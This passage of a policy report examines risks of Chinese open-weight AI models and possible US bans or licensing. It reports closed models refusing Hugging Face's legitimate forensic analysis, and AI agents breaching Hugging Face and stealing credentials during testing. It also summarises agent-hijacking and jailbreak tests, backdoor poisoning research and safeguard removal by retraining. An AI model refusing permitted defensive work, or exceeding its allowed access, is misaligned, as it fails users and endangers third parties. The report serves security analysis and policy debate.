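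The US agencies also make a more troubling suggestion in their advisory, that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. This could spoil a stolen training set, but as The Next Web points out, a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, acknowledges in its paper *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that it is difficult to protect models without discouraging legitimate use, including distillation authorised by the developer. A business that pays for permission to train a small customer-service model on a larger one's answers may send thousands of similar requests, just as an unauthorised distiller would.

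## What risks do Chinese open-weight models pose to their users and to others?

Running a Chinese model on hardware outside China keeps the user's data out of China but does not change how the model behaves. The model may still write insecure code, follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email, or repeat the Chinese government's version of history. For everyone else, the main danger is that criminals will use the model for cyberattacks. That danger comes from publishing a capable model's weights and would be much the same if the developer were American. Nobody appears to have publicly shown a deliberate backdoor in a leading Chinese developer's model, although a well-hidden one would be very hard to find.

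| Risk | Who mainly bears it | Does running the model outside China remove it? | Does it come from Chinese origin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data reaching the Chinese government | Users and their customers | Yes | Yes |
| Hijacked agents | Users | No | No, though some Chinese models have resisted attacks poorly |
| Insecure code after political prompts | People who rely on the code | No | Probably |
| Deliberate backdoors | Users and their customers | No | Any developer could add one, but Beijing can put pressure on Chinese developers |
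| Political slant | Readers | No | Mostly |
| Cyberattacks and other crime | The victims | No | No |
| Military use | Rival countries | No | Partly |

### Data sent to China

China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires companies to support and assist state intelligence work (Fedasiuk, 2026, *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*). The law covers Moonshot and DeepSeek, which receive every request sent through their own apps and APIs. A single API request can include background documents and the earlier conversation, up to 100,000 words for DeepSeek's V3. A start-up that builds a coding assistant on DeepSeek's API therefore sends DeepSeek pieces of its own source code. Fedasiuk believes this puts the code in a database that the Chinese government can open, but gives no example of the government doing so.

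The developer may also leak data by accident. VentureBeat, a technology news site, mentions an exposed DeepSeek database that the security company Wiz found in January 2025, as well as flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

These problems do not affect a copy run on the user's own machines or by a US host such as NVIDIA. But the host may not have checked how the model behaves. According to Just Security, Microsoft is the only major cloud provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a particular Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft now says in its documentation that models it does not sell directly, including Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", so customers have to assess the risks themselves.

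### Hijacked agents

In agent hijacking, as CAISI defines it, an attacker hides malicious instructions in the emails, websites or files that an AI agent reads, so that the agent follows them instead of doing what the user asked. Running the model locally doesn't protect against this, because the agent still reads material from outside.

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models in 2025. The most secure of them, R1-0528, was on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent. In simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. CAISI ran the downloaded weights rather than using DeepSeek's API, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the results apply to people who run their own copies.

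Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each model and hid it in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of the attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed US models, though this test used only one malicious task.

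The comparison somewhat favours the closed models, because CAISI tested them with their US developers' extra filters on. It added none to GLM-5.2, because the downloadable weights come without them. A company could add its own filters and limit what the agent can access. For hijacking, GLM-5.2's results make it hard to accept Just Security's argument that no Chinese model would come close to meeting a proper security standard.

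### Insecure code

DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code when a prompt mentions subjects that are politically sensitive in China, according to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, a US security company, gave R1 50 programming tasks and varied a phrase saying who the code was for, such as "a financial institution based in Tibet". It used 121 versions of the phrase, including a blank one, and ran each task five times with each version:

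121 × 50 × 5 = 30,250 prompts.

Another language model graded the code. A CrowdStrike analyst checked 85 of the answers by hand and found that the grader was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with no added phrase and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike reports this as a relative increase of almost 50%. In absolute terms, it is 8 percentage points, or about 20 more vulnerable answers out of 250. With 120 phrases tested, a few could differ from the baseline by that much by chance. The overall pattern is better evidence, because mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, all made the code significantly less secure.

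CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to sabotage code. It suggests that DeepSeek trained the model to follow Chinese content rules, which require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and that R1 learned to associate these groups with something bad. That association may have affected the code it writes. CrowdStrike acknowledges that it does not have enough information to be sure.

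CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. Because the weights were public, CrowdStrike could run the model without DeepSeek's filters and read its reasoning. Even without the filters, R1 sometimes planned the whole program and then refused to write it, so the refusals came from the weights.

The same bias appeared, often more strongly, in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. A product can therefore have this bias even if its base model is American. But R1 is almost two years old, and these results may not apply to DeepSeek V4 Pro or Kimi K3.

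### Deliberate backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone deliberately trains into a model to appear only in response to a particular trigger. For instance, a model could write flawed code only for one particular defence contractor.

Fedasiuk cites research by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to put a backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters. An outsider who got a few hundred documents into a developer's training data might therefore be able to add a backdoor, whether the developer was Chinese or American. A developer could add one to its own model far more easily. Beijing's power over Chinese companies is a reason to take that possibility seriously, but it is not evidence that any of them has done so.

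Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor unless the testers can guess the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of five tokens and the model recognises 100,000 different tokens. The number of possible sequences is

(10<sup>5</sup>)<sup>5</sup> = 10<sup>25</sup>,

which is far too many to try. CrowdStrike found R1's bias partly because it could guess which political subjects might matter. Published weights help, since researchers can test a fixed copy as often as they like, but they still cannot predict from the weights what the model will do in every situation.

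Fedasiuk warns about backdoors but does not name a model from a leading Chinese developer that has one. The R1 result is the closest thing to an example, and CrowdStrike thinks it was probably an accident. The tests are so limited that the lack of a known case is only slightly reassuring.

There is more evidence of tampering with the files people download. By April 2025, the security company Protect AI had found about 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, according to Fedasiuk. Anyone can upload a model there, and the count isn't limited to Chinese models. Kimi K3 users can reduce this risk by downloading the model from Moonshot's own page instead of a stranger's modified copy.

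### Political slant

In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as US models did. iHLS, a security news site, reports that CAISI asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics and found the slant in both English and Chinese.

The language made more difference for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI found agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. This is hard to reconcile with Just Security's statement that each new Chinese model has been more closely aligned with the party in every language. However, CAISI released these results in December 2025, and later models could be different.

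The slant can also affect answers on topics outside China. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states, according to Just Security. Someone using a search tool or writing assistant built on a Chinese model might not know to look out for such distortions. A company with the weights can try to train the slant out, which it could not do with only API access.

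American models can be slanted too. Uren (2025) discussed CrowdStrike's study under a headline accusing both DeepSeek and Elon Musk's Grok of toeing the party line. But Chinese developers must legally follow the state's content rules, so they are less free to correct the slant.

### Help with crime

R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for US models. By contrast, GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cybersecurity requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused to develop an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) in ten tasks that did not state a malicious purpose. Security professionals also write exploits to test their own systems, which makes it difficult to decide what a model should refuse.

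GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than US models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured how often the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

CAISI treats its results as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model, Chinese or American, can remove its safeguards. Better refusals would still discourage casual misuse.

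Criminals have already used Chinese models. Google's threat researchers identified malware that prompts Qwen to write code during a break-in, according to Fedasiuk. Fedasiuk also cites large increases in AI-assisted crime, but those figures do not show which models the criminals used.

### Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before Moonshot released the model's weights. The assessment used two main tests.

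The first, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can and scores points for reaching milestones. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that K3 scored 32.2%, while the top US models, which the testers did not name, averaged 76.2%. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets the attacker run any code on the target, while the US models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

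GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% in this comparison and 21.4% in CAISI's separate report. Since one model's score can vary by three points, K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is less certain than the US models' large lead over K3.

The other test simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 computers. The attack would take a human expert around 20 hours, and its 32 steps include stealing passwords, moving between computers and copying out data. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the top US models. TechInformed points out that the later steps require more work and specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 has probably done less than half the work.

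K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best closed models had succeeded in six or seven. Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, and K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If it is 10%, an attacker who tries seven times has roughly an even chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.9<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.52.

The testers concluded that, under the conditions of the test, K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself. They gave K3 its initial access to the simulated network, which was deliberately built with a route through its weaknesses. The network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas on a real network each failed attempt could alert the victim.

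The test may also have understated what K3 could do. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, says its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" open models because the institute did not adjust it to get the best results from them. The same is probably true of K3, and the testers could run only some of their usual evaluations on it.

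The testers also switched off the US models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. A criminal using the public versions would have to get past those safeguards, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. K3 may therefore be more useful to criminals, relative to US models, than the scores suggest. Retrying an attack is also cheap with some open models. UK AISI estimated that a full-length run on the simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for two older Claude models.

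The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 was weak at hacking because Moonshot had distilled Claude, whose filters block advanced attack requests. This may be right, but Moonshot's next model showed that developers can also improve a model's hacking skills through their own training.

### Removing cyberattack data from K3.1 Pro

While training K3.1 Pro, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Moonshot removed both from the version it planned to publish but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

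Moonshot tested both versions on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each version received the source code and a hint, and had three attempts to gain the ability to run any code. The published version scored 81% and the unrestricted one 90.5%. Removing the data doubled the failure rate, but the published version still did better than K3. The test was internal, so these scores cannot be compared with K3's on ExploitBench.

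Removing security data from a model's training should be harder to reverse than training the model to refuse, because an attacker would have to teach it the missing skills. That would take security data and enough chips to train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, which few criminals have, though a government could probably do it.

Moonshot says it does not want to publish weights that extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It argues that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that open models help organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review. However, criminals may gain more from a downloadable model than from a slightly better closed one, because the developer of a closed model can block them.

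### Military use

Just Security describes the Chinese military's use of these models as a threat to Americans but gives no details. The military does not need published weights, because the government could probably get a model directly from its developer. Publishing the weights matters more for armed forces and armed groups elsewhere that could not build a comparable model, though they could use an American open-weight model in the same way.

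### Defending Hugging Face with GLM-5.2

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face by uploading a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's servers. It then stole passwords and other credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the agent.

It first tried closed models through commercial APIs. The records contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a victim investigating an attack from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the blocked models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

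Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company's systems. CAISI worries that GLM-5.2 will work with attack code, but that was useful here. An American open-weight model could have done the same job if it had been capable enough.

The models that breached Hugging Face were also American. OpenAI said its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had caused the breach during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Anthropic later reported that its models had attacked three other organisations, as Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* notes.

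Hugging Face says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on closed models. It advises other organisations to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it in an emergency.

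## Could the United States ban or license Chinese models at home?

The US government could probably use its existing powers to get Chinese models removed from the large American cloud services. It could do much less about copies that people run on their own machines. So far it has removed only DeepSeek's products, and only from federal systems. Private companies remain free to use Chinese models in their own business. Requiring models to pass safety tests before Americans can use them would probably take a new law.

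### What is already in force

On 24 July 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove any they had. The department made the order public on 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*, and the Federal Register published the notice the next day. Mullin acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the department, on the advice of a council of federal agencies, keep risky technology out of government purchases.

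The order also covers other companies' products that use "DeepSeek implementations", so an agency cannot get around it by hiring an American vendor that runs DeepSeek's weights on American servers. The wording may even cover a product built on the version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers.

Many civilian contractors must check whether they or their subcontractors supplied DeepSeek products to the government or used them on a government contract. They have three business days to report any they find, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that agencies could ask for an exception within 60 days of the order. That period ended on 22 September, almost four weeks before the order became public, so most suppliers probably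 learned of the order too late to ask an agency to request an exception.

The department's reasons mostly concern DeepSeek's own apps and API, which send data to servers in China. The department also warned that the models themselves might contain malware. But according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), the evidence the department cited was research on flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Those flaws do not affect a copy of the weights on a government server.

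The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence issued separate DeepSeek orders for military and intelligence systems, and these orders are narrower than the civilian one, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). The Pentagon had already banned DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the investment firm behind it, under the defence act for fiscal year 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei's AI Chips* (2026). One Pentagon agency began blocking DeepSeek in January 2025, and the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department also barred it from government devices (NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*).

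New York, Tennessee, Texas and Virginia have restricted DeepSeek within their own governments. Some US allies have done the same. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it on their computers in February 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

The civilian order does not cover Moonshot's or Alibaba's models. In September, Reuters found that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, according to NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*. The Pentagon had put Alibaba on its list of Chinese military companies in June (Holland & Knight, 2026), but that list does not stop a civilian agency or a private business from running Alibaba's Qwen models.

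### What a wider ban would disrupt

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese models. Their Republican chairmen published the results on 20 November.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the US. One version helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer or has a commercial agreement with one.

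DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It counted every family that had cost at least $5,000 to run, so some of these uses may be minor. The company could replace most of them almost immediately, but replacing one model inside a larger system might take up to six months, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). A ban with six months' notice would therefore be inconvenient but manageable for DoorDash. It could be much harder for a start-up whose whole product depends on one model.

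*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, accounted for 60% of the tokens that Americans requested through OpenRouter in August 2026. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of the whole market, but a ban would affect more than a few enthusiasts.

### Why the Entity List is the wrong tool

In 2025, the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI developers on the Entity List. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes this as a way to cut off US access to their models. But the list controls exports, not imports such as an American's download of Qwen.

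Z.ai has been on the Entity List since January 2025. According to Just Security, Hugging Face could still lawfully run Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model, and the American programming tools Cursor and Windsurf have both used the company's models.

A listing does affect what Americans send to the developer. A company might need a licence to include controlled technical data in a prompt sent to Z.ai's API in China, as might an engineer who shares unpublished chip designs with Z.ai. A listing also worries lawyers and investors, so some companies may stop using a model even though they could legally continue. But that is a side effect, and to control the use of Chinese models in the US, the government needs a law that covers imports, services or use.

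### The main options

The table lists the proposals roughly from broadest to narrowest, except for safety tests, which could be broad or narrow depending on the pass mark.

| Proposal | Legal basis | Who must comply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import ban | A new law, such as Senator Hawley's bill | Anyone who brings Chinese AI technology into the US | The bill's definition covers almost all software |
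| Emergency order | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Americans who deal with the named developers | Many users have no dealings with the developer |
| Hosting rule | ICTS authority | Cloud companies and services that pass on requests | Private copies remain in use |
| Liability for hosts | Unclear; probably emergency powers or a new law | Cloud companies | No host can guarantee that a model is secure |
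| Warnings and disclosure | Warnings need no new power; mandatory disclosure probably does | Companies that use Chinese models, if disclosure is mandatory | Customers learn little about the actual risk |
| Procurement ban | The 2018 supply chain act or a new law | Federal agencies and their contractors | Most private use continues |
| Safety tests | A new law, or an ICTS rule for foreign models | Developers, hosts and possibly users | Users can alter a model after it passes |

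### Senator Hawley's import ban

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed American investors. The bill would ban imports of AI technology and intellectual property developed or produced in China, starting 180 days after it became law. It would also ban exports of AI technology to China. Anyone who deliberately broke either ban would face the criminal penalties in US export control law, which include up to 20 years in prison.

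The bill's definition of AI includes any automated system that uses computation to "determine outcomes" or "collect data". Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, point out that this covers all software. Chinese engineers have contributed code to PyTorch, NumPy and vLLM, free programs that American AI companies use routinely. A company running Meta's Llama with vLLM could therefore break a law intended to keep out DeepSeek. Gupta and Reddie also doubt that the Justice and Commerce departments have enough staff to enforce such a broad ban.

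Congress could fix the definition by naming model weights and setting a minimum size. It would still have to deal with models already in the country, because someone who downloaded Qwen before the deadline would not be importing anything by continuing to run it.

Another part of the bill might apply to downloads even before the import ban took effect. It would prohibit Americans from transferring information about AI research directly from a Chinese company, with fines of up to $100 million for organisations. A prosecutor could argue that downloading weights from Alibaba's own page breaks this rule. The argument would be weaker if the weights came from another American.

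Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse in early January 2027 unless it does so before then.

### Emergency powers

The president could act without Congress by declaring a national emergency over Chinese AI and prohibiting transactions with its developers. Administration officials floated this idea after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, according to Just Security.

An emergency order would work well against business deals. It could stop Microsoft, Amazon or Google from agreeing to share revenue with Moonshot. It would work less well against Airbnb, which uses Qwen but has no deal with Alibaba to cancel. The government could argue that accepting Qwen's licence is a transaction with Alibaba, but a court might disagree because the licence is free and public. Weights may also count as informational materials, which the emergency law exempts.

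### A rule for hosts, and two precedents

The ICTS authority rests on the same emergency law but gives the Commerce Department a more specific power. President Trump created the authority by executive order in 2019 and extended the underlying emergency in May 2026 (Govly's *Continuation of National Emergency for ICTS Supply Chain Security* (2026)). Commerce could use it to bar American companies from hosting Chinese models or passing requests to Chinese APIs, as Just Security proposes.

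Officials drafted rules of this kind in summer 2025, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them. Kimi K3's release and White House staff changes have since strengthened supporters of tighter controls, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*.

Commerce has used the power against a single company before. In June 2024 it prohibited Kaspersky, a Russian company, from selling its antivirus software. Russian law could compel Kaspersky to help the intelligence services, and its software had privileged access to customers' computers. Commerce considered that risk unacceptable however well the product worked. It could make a similar argument about Moonshot, which has a similar duty under Chinese law.

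The comparison with Kaspersky is limited because its program needed constant updates from the company, which created a live connection that Moscow could exploit. Kimi K3's weights on an American server send nothing to Moonshot. Existing copies of a model are also harder to deal with, because they work just as well without updates. Commerce made old copies of Kaspersky's software steadily less useful by stopping the company from updating them in the US, and it did not penalise people who kept using them.

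The other precedent is a January 2025 rule on internet-connected cars. Commerce defined the technology that concerned it, then prohibited it whenever the supplier was under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. A similar rule would suit AI models better in one respect, since new Chinese developers appear often and Commerce would not need to investigate each one separately. But it would probably be harder to enforce, because thousands of companies run AI models, sometimes without knowing who trained them, while there are only a few dozen major car makers and they know who supplies their parts.

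Commerce also exempted most open-source software from the car rule. To restrict open-weight models, it would have to explain why they need stricter treatment, perhaps because weights are much harder to inspect than source code.

The law behind the ICTS authority covers the use of a technology as well as its sale, so Commerce could go further and prohibit Americans from running Chinese models at all. Enforcing such a rule against people running private copies would be much harder than enforcing one against Amazon or Microsoft.

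### Making hosts liable

In 2025 the White House considered an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*.

There is a good argument for putting more responsibility on hosts. A large cloud company can test a model, add filters and watch for attacks, while many of its customers cannot. If hosts had to pay for some of the damage, they would have a reason to test models before selling access to them.

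Requiring a guarantee would be too strict, however. A well-hidden backdoor could escape any amount of testing, so a careful company would probably stop offering Chinese models. A small host with few assets would have less to lose in court and might continue. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, warned that frightening off the largest cloud companies would "just drive startups to sketchier providers". Hosts could more easily accept liability for skipping specified precautions, because they could find out in advance what they had to do.

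The legal basis is also uncertain. A president cannot normally create new grounds for private lawsuits by executive order. The administration would probably have to use its emergency powers to make liability a condition of permission to host Chinese models, or ask Congress to pass a law.

### Warnings, disclosure and government purchasing

Officials can discourage the use of Chinese models without prohibiting it. In 2025 the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an advisory that would have warned companies about Chinese AI developers. By November 2026, the Treasury Department and the White House science office were discussing whether to require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

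Pressure may already be discouraging companies from using Chinese models. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the House committees it would explore phasing them out because of "geopolitical risk". But SpaceX bought Cursor's maker in August and develops its own Grok models, so it also has a commercial reason to replace Kimi.

Just Security argues that labels would mean little without public test results. If Airbnb had to say it uses Qwen, guests might assume Alibaba could read their messages, although Airbnb runs the model on American servers. Disclosure would be more useful if it also covered where the model runs and who has tested it.

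Purchasing rules are easier to enforce because the government can write them into contracts and inspect the work. A bipartisan House bill introduced in 2025 would keep all Chinese AI models out of federal executive agencies, along with models from Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to ThePrint. The House committees' report recommends a similar ban for federal systems and contract work, with a narrow process for waivers. It also recommends keeping Chinese models out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure and barring recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on them (Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*).

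Such rules can also affect private use. A software company with one government customer may find it simpler to drop Qwen from its product altogether than to maintain two versions. A company with no government customers would not have that reason to drop it.

### Safety tests as a condition of sale

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the government to test all highly capable models, American and Chinese, open and closed. In Just Security, he proposes letting developers offer a model in the US only after it passes tests for cyberattack skills, help with biological weapons and the risk of escaping human control. The government could withdraw approval if later tests revealed a problem. He points out that China already requires approval before a company offers an AI model to the public there, though its tests focus on political content.

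President Trump's June 2026 executive order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models, according to K&L Gates' *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026). The voluntary testing system that followed does not restrict open models after their release. A president can replace an executive order, but a testing requirement for American models would be much more likely to survive a court challenge if Congress passed it.

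*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, whose author also wrote a report on Chinese models for the think tank CNAS, proposes a slower route. The government would first test Chinese models and publish the results. The Commerce Department's standards institute would then write voluntary standards for trustworthy models. Cloud companies might adopt these standards to satisfy their customers, and agencies could later write them into contracts. Finally, Commerce could use the test results to decide which models, developers and uses to restrict under its ICTS authority. The paper estimates that the testing would cost $60 million a year.

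Along with money, indecision at the Commerce Department has been a problem. A former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months because the department's leaders could not decide what to do with them.

MacCarthy's tests cover dangers that any advanced model might pose. The other proposal would also test for hijacking, backdoors and ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. Chinese companies would have little chance of passing a test of political opinions because they have to follow China's content rules. Such a test would also invite a free speech challenge from American users. Tests for hijacking are easier to defend because a hijacked agent harms its user regardless of the model's political slant.

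If a test limited only cyberattack skills, Kimi K3 might pass while the best American models failed, because K3 was much less skilled than they were in government tests. But a regulator would have good reason to set a stricter limit for open-weight models, because their developers cannot cut off people who misuse them. The same limit would apply to Moonshot's models and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, but it would mostly affect Chinese companies because they publish the strongest open models.

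Another difficulty is that testing whether a model refuses harmful requests would reveal little about the versions that criminals use, because retraining can remove most refusals. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the House report, Z.ai's newest model refused about 95% of harmful requests, but only 3% to 6% after someone retrained it for an estimated $4,400.

MacCarthy (2026) replies in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, so the risk of removal is no reason to leave them out of open ones. That is a fair argument for requiring safeguards, which still deter casual misuse, but it does not help a regulator decide whether an open model is safe to publish. For that, testers would have to measure what the model can do with its safeguards removed. Developers who wanted approval would have to remove dangerous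 skills from the model itself, as Moonshot tried to do with K3.1 Pro.

CAISI can test a published model without the developer's help, because anyone can download it. The British and American institutes assessed K3 before Moonshot published its weights. But if Moonshot published a model without warning, testing could begin only after people had started downloading it.

### A start-up that runs Qwen

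A hypothetical American start-up downloaded the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 in August 2026, fine-tuned it on its own customer records, and now runs it on its own servers to answer questions for hotels. It sends Alibaba no data or money. This is currently legal, and the start-up could even sell the service to a civilian agency, because the October order covers only DeepSeek.

| Policy | Running the August copy | Downloading the next Qwen |
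|---|---|---|
| Import ban on the Hawley model | Probably legal | Illegal once the ban takes effect |
| ICTS rule for hosts | Legal, unless the start-up counts as a host | Legal, but American websites may have to remove the file |
| Testing licence | Legal if the model passes or is too weak to need a test | Legal once the new version passes |

Under the import ban, the start-up could keep improving its August copy of Qwen but couldn't move to newer versions, while competitors abroad could. It might switch to an American open-weight model. The best of these ranked tenth among open models, behind six Chinese ones, in the latest independent ranking that the House committees reviewed.

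Under a hosting rule, whether the start-up's service was legal would depend on how the rule defined a host. The start-up runs the model for itself, but its customers send questions and receive the model's answers. Commerce could borrow the distinction in Moonshot's K3 licence between selling general access to a model and building it into a particular product. That would allow the hotel service but ban a business from renting out Qwen by the token.

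The start-up would be more exposed if it rented its servers. A cloud company that rents out bare chips does not normally know which model a customer runs on them. If the rule still made the cloud company responsible, the company would have to inspect its customers' files or make them promise not to use Chinese models.

Under a testing licence, the government would have to decide whether the start-up's changes require a new test. Fine-tuning on hotel records is unlikely to make a model dangerous, and a full test of every altered version would be too expensive for most small companies. But if no altered version needed a test, someone could train an approved model to write attack code and claim that the approval still applied. As a compromise, the government could approve the original model for most uses and require a new test only when a developer adds dangerous skills or removes safeguards.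 A 27-billion-parameter model might also be weak enough to need no test.

### Old copies, new names and foreign hosts

None of these policies could recall the copies people already have. The government could prohibit their use, and large companies such as Airbnb would probably comply, because they have auditors, employees who might report them and a reputation to protect. A hobbyist running a model on a desktop computer would have little reason to fear enforcement. A ban would have more effect after a year or two, as old copies fall behind newer models.

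Derivatives are harder to identify. The House committees' report warns that a model can be "adapted, renamed, and passed into other products". For example, the public learned that Cursor's Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 only after an independent developer worked it out. A website can recognise an exact copy of a banned file by its digital fingerprint, but even light fine-tuning changes the fingerprint.

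*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that one of the committees' 12 recommendations is an "AI bill of materials", a list of a product's components that would include the model it was built on. The list would help honest companies that do not know what their suppliers use. It would not expose a supplier that lied, though a false statement in a government contract can lead to heavy penalties.

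A law would also have to say when a model stops being Chinese. If an American company trains Qwen further until most of its weights have changed, the result still began as Alibaba's work. If the company trains an American model on Qwen's answers, the result contains none of Alibaba's weights but may share some of Qwen's political slant. The Atlantic Council raises similar questions about Chinese models that American start-ups improve and companies in Europe later host.

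MacCarthy rejects the claim that a ban on open weights would be unenforceable. Most people get models from Hugging Face or run them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which must obey American law. He compares banned models to other illegal material that remains available online but ordinary users and businesses avoid. He thinks the real gap in enforcement is foreign companies, and he proposes to close it through cooperation with other governments, including China's.

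The US could prohibit Americans from buying access to Kimi from a host in Singapore, for example, and payment records would help investigators find violations. A rule that restricted only American hosts would make matters worse, because a company that now runs Kimi on US servers might switch to the Singapore host and send its customers' data abroad, which is the risk officials mention most often.

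### Who wants which policy?

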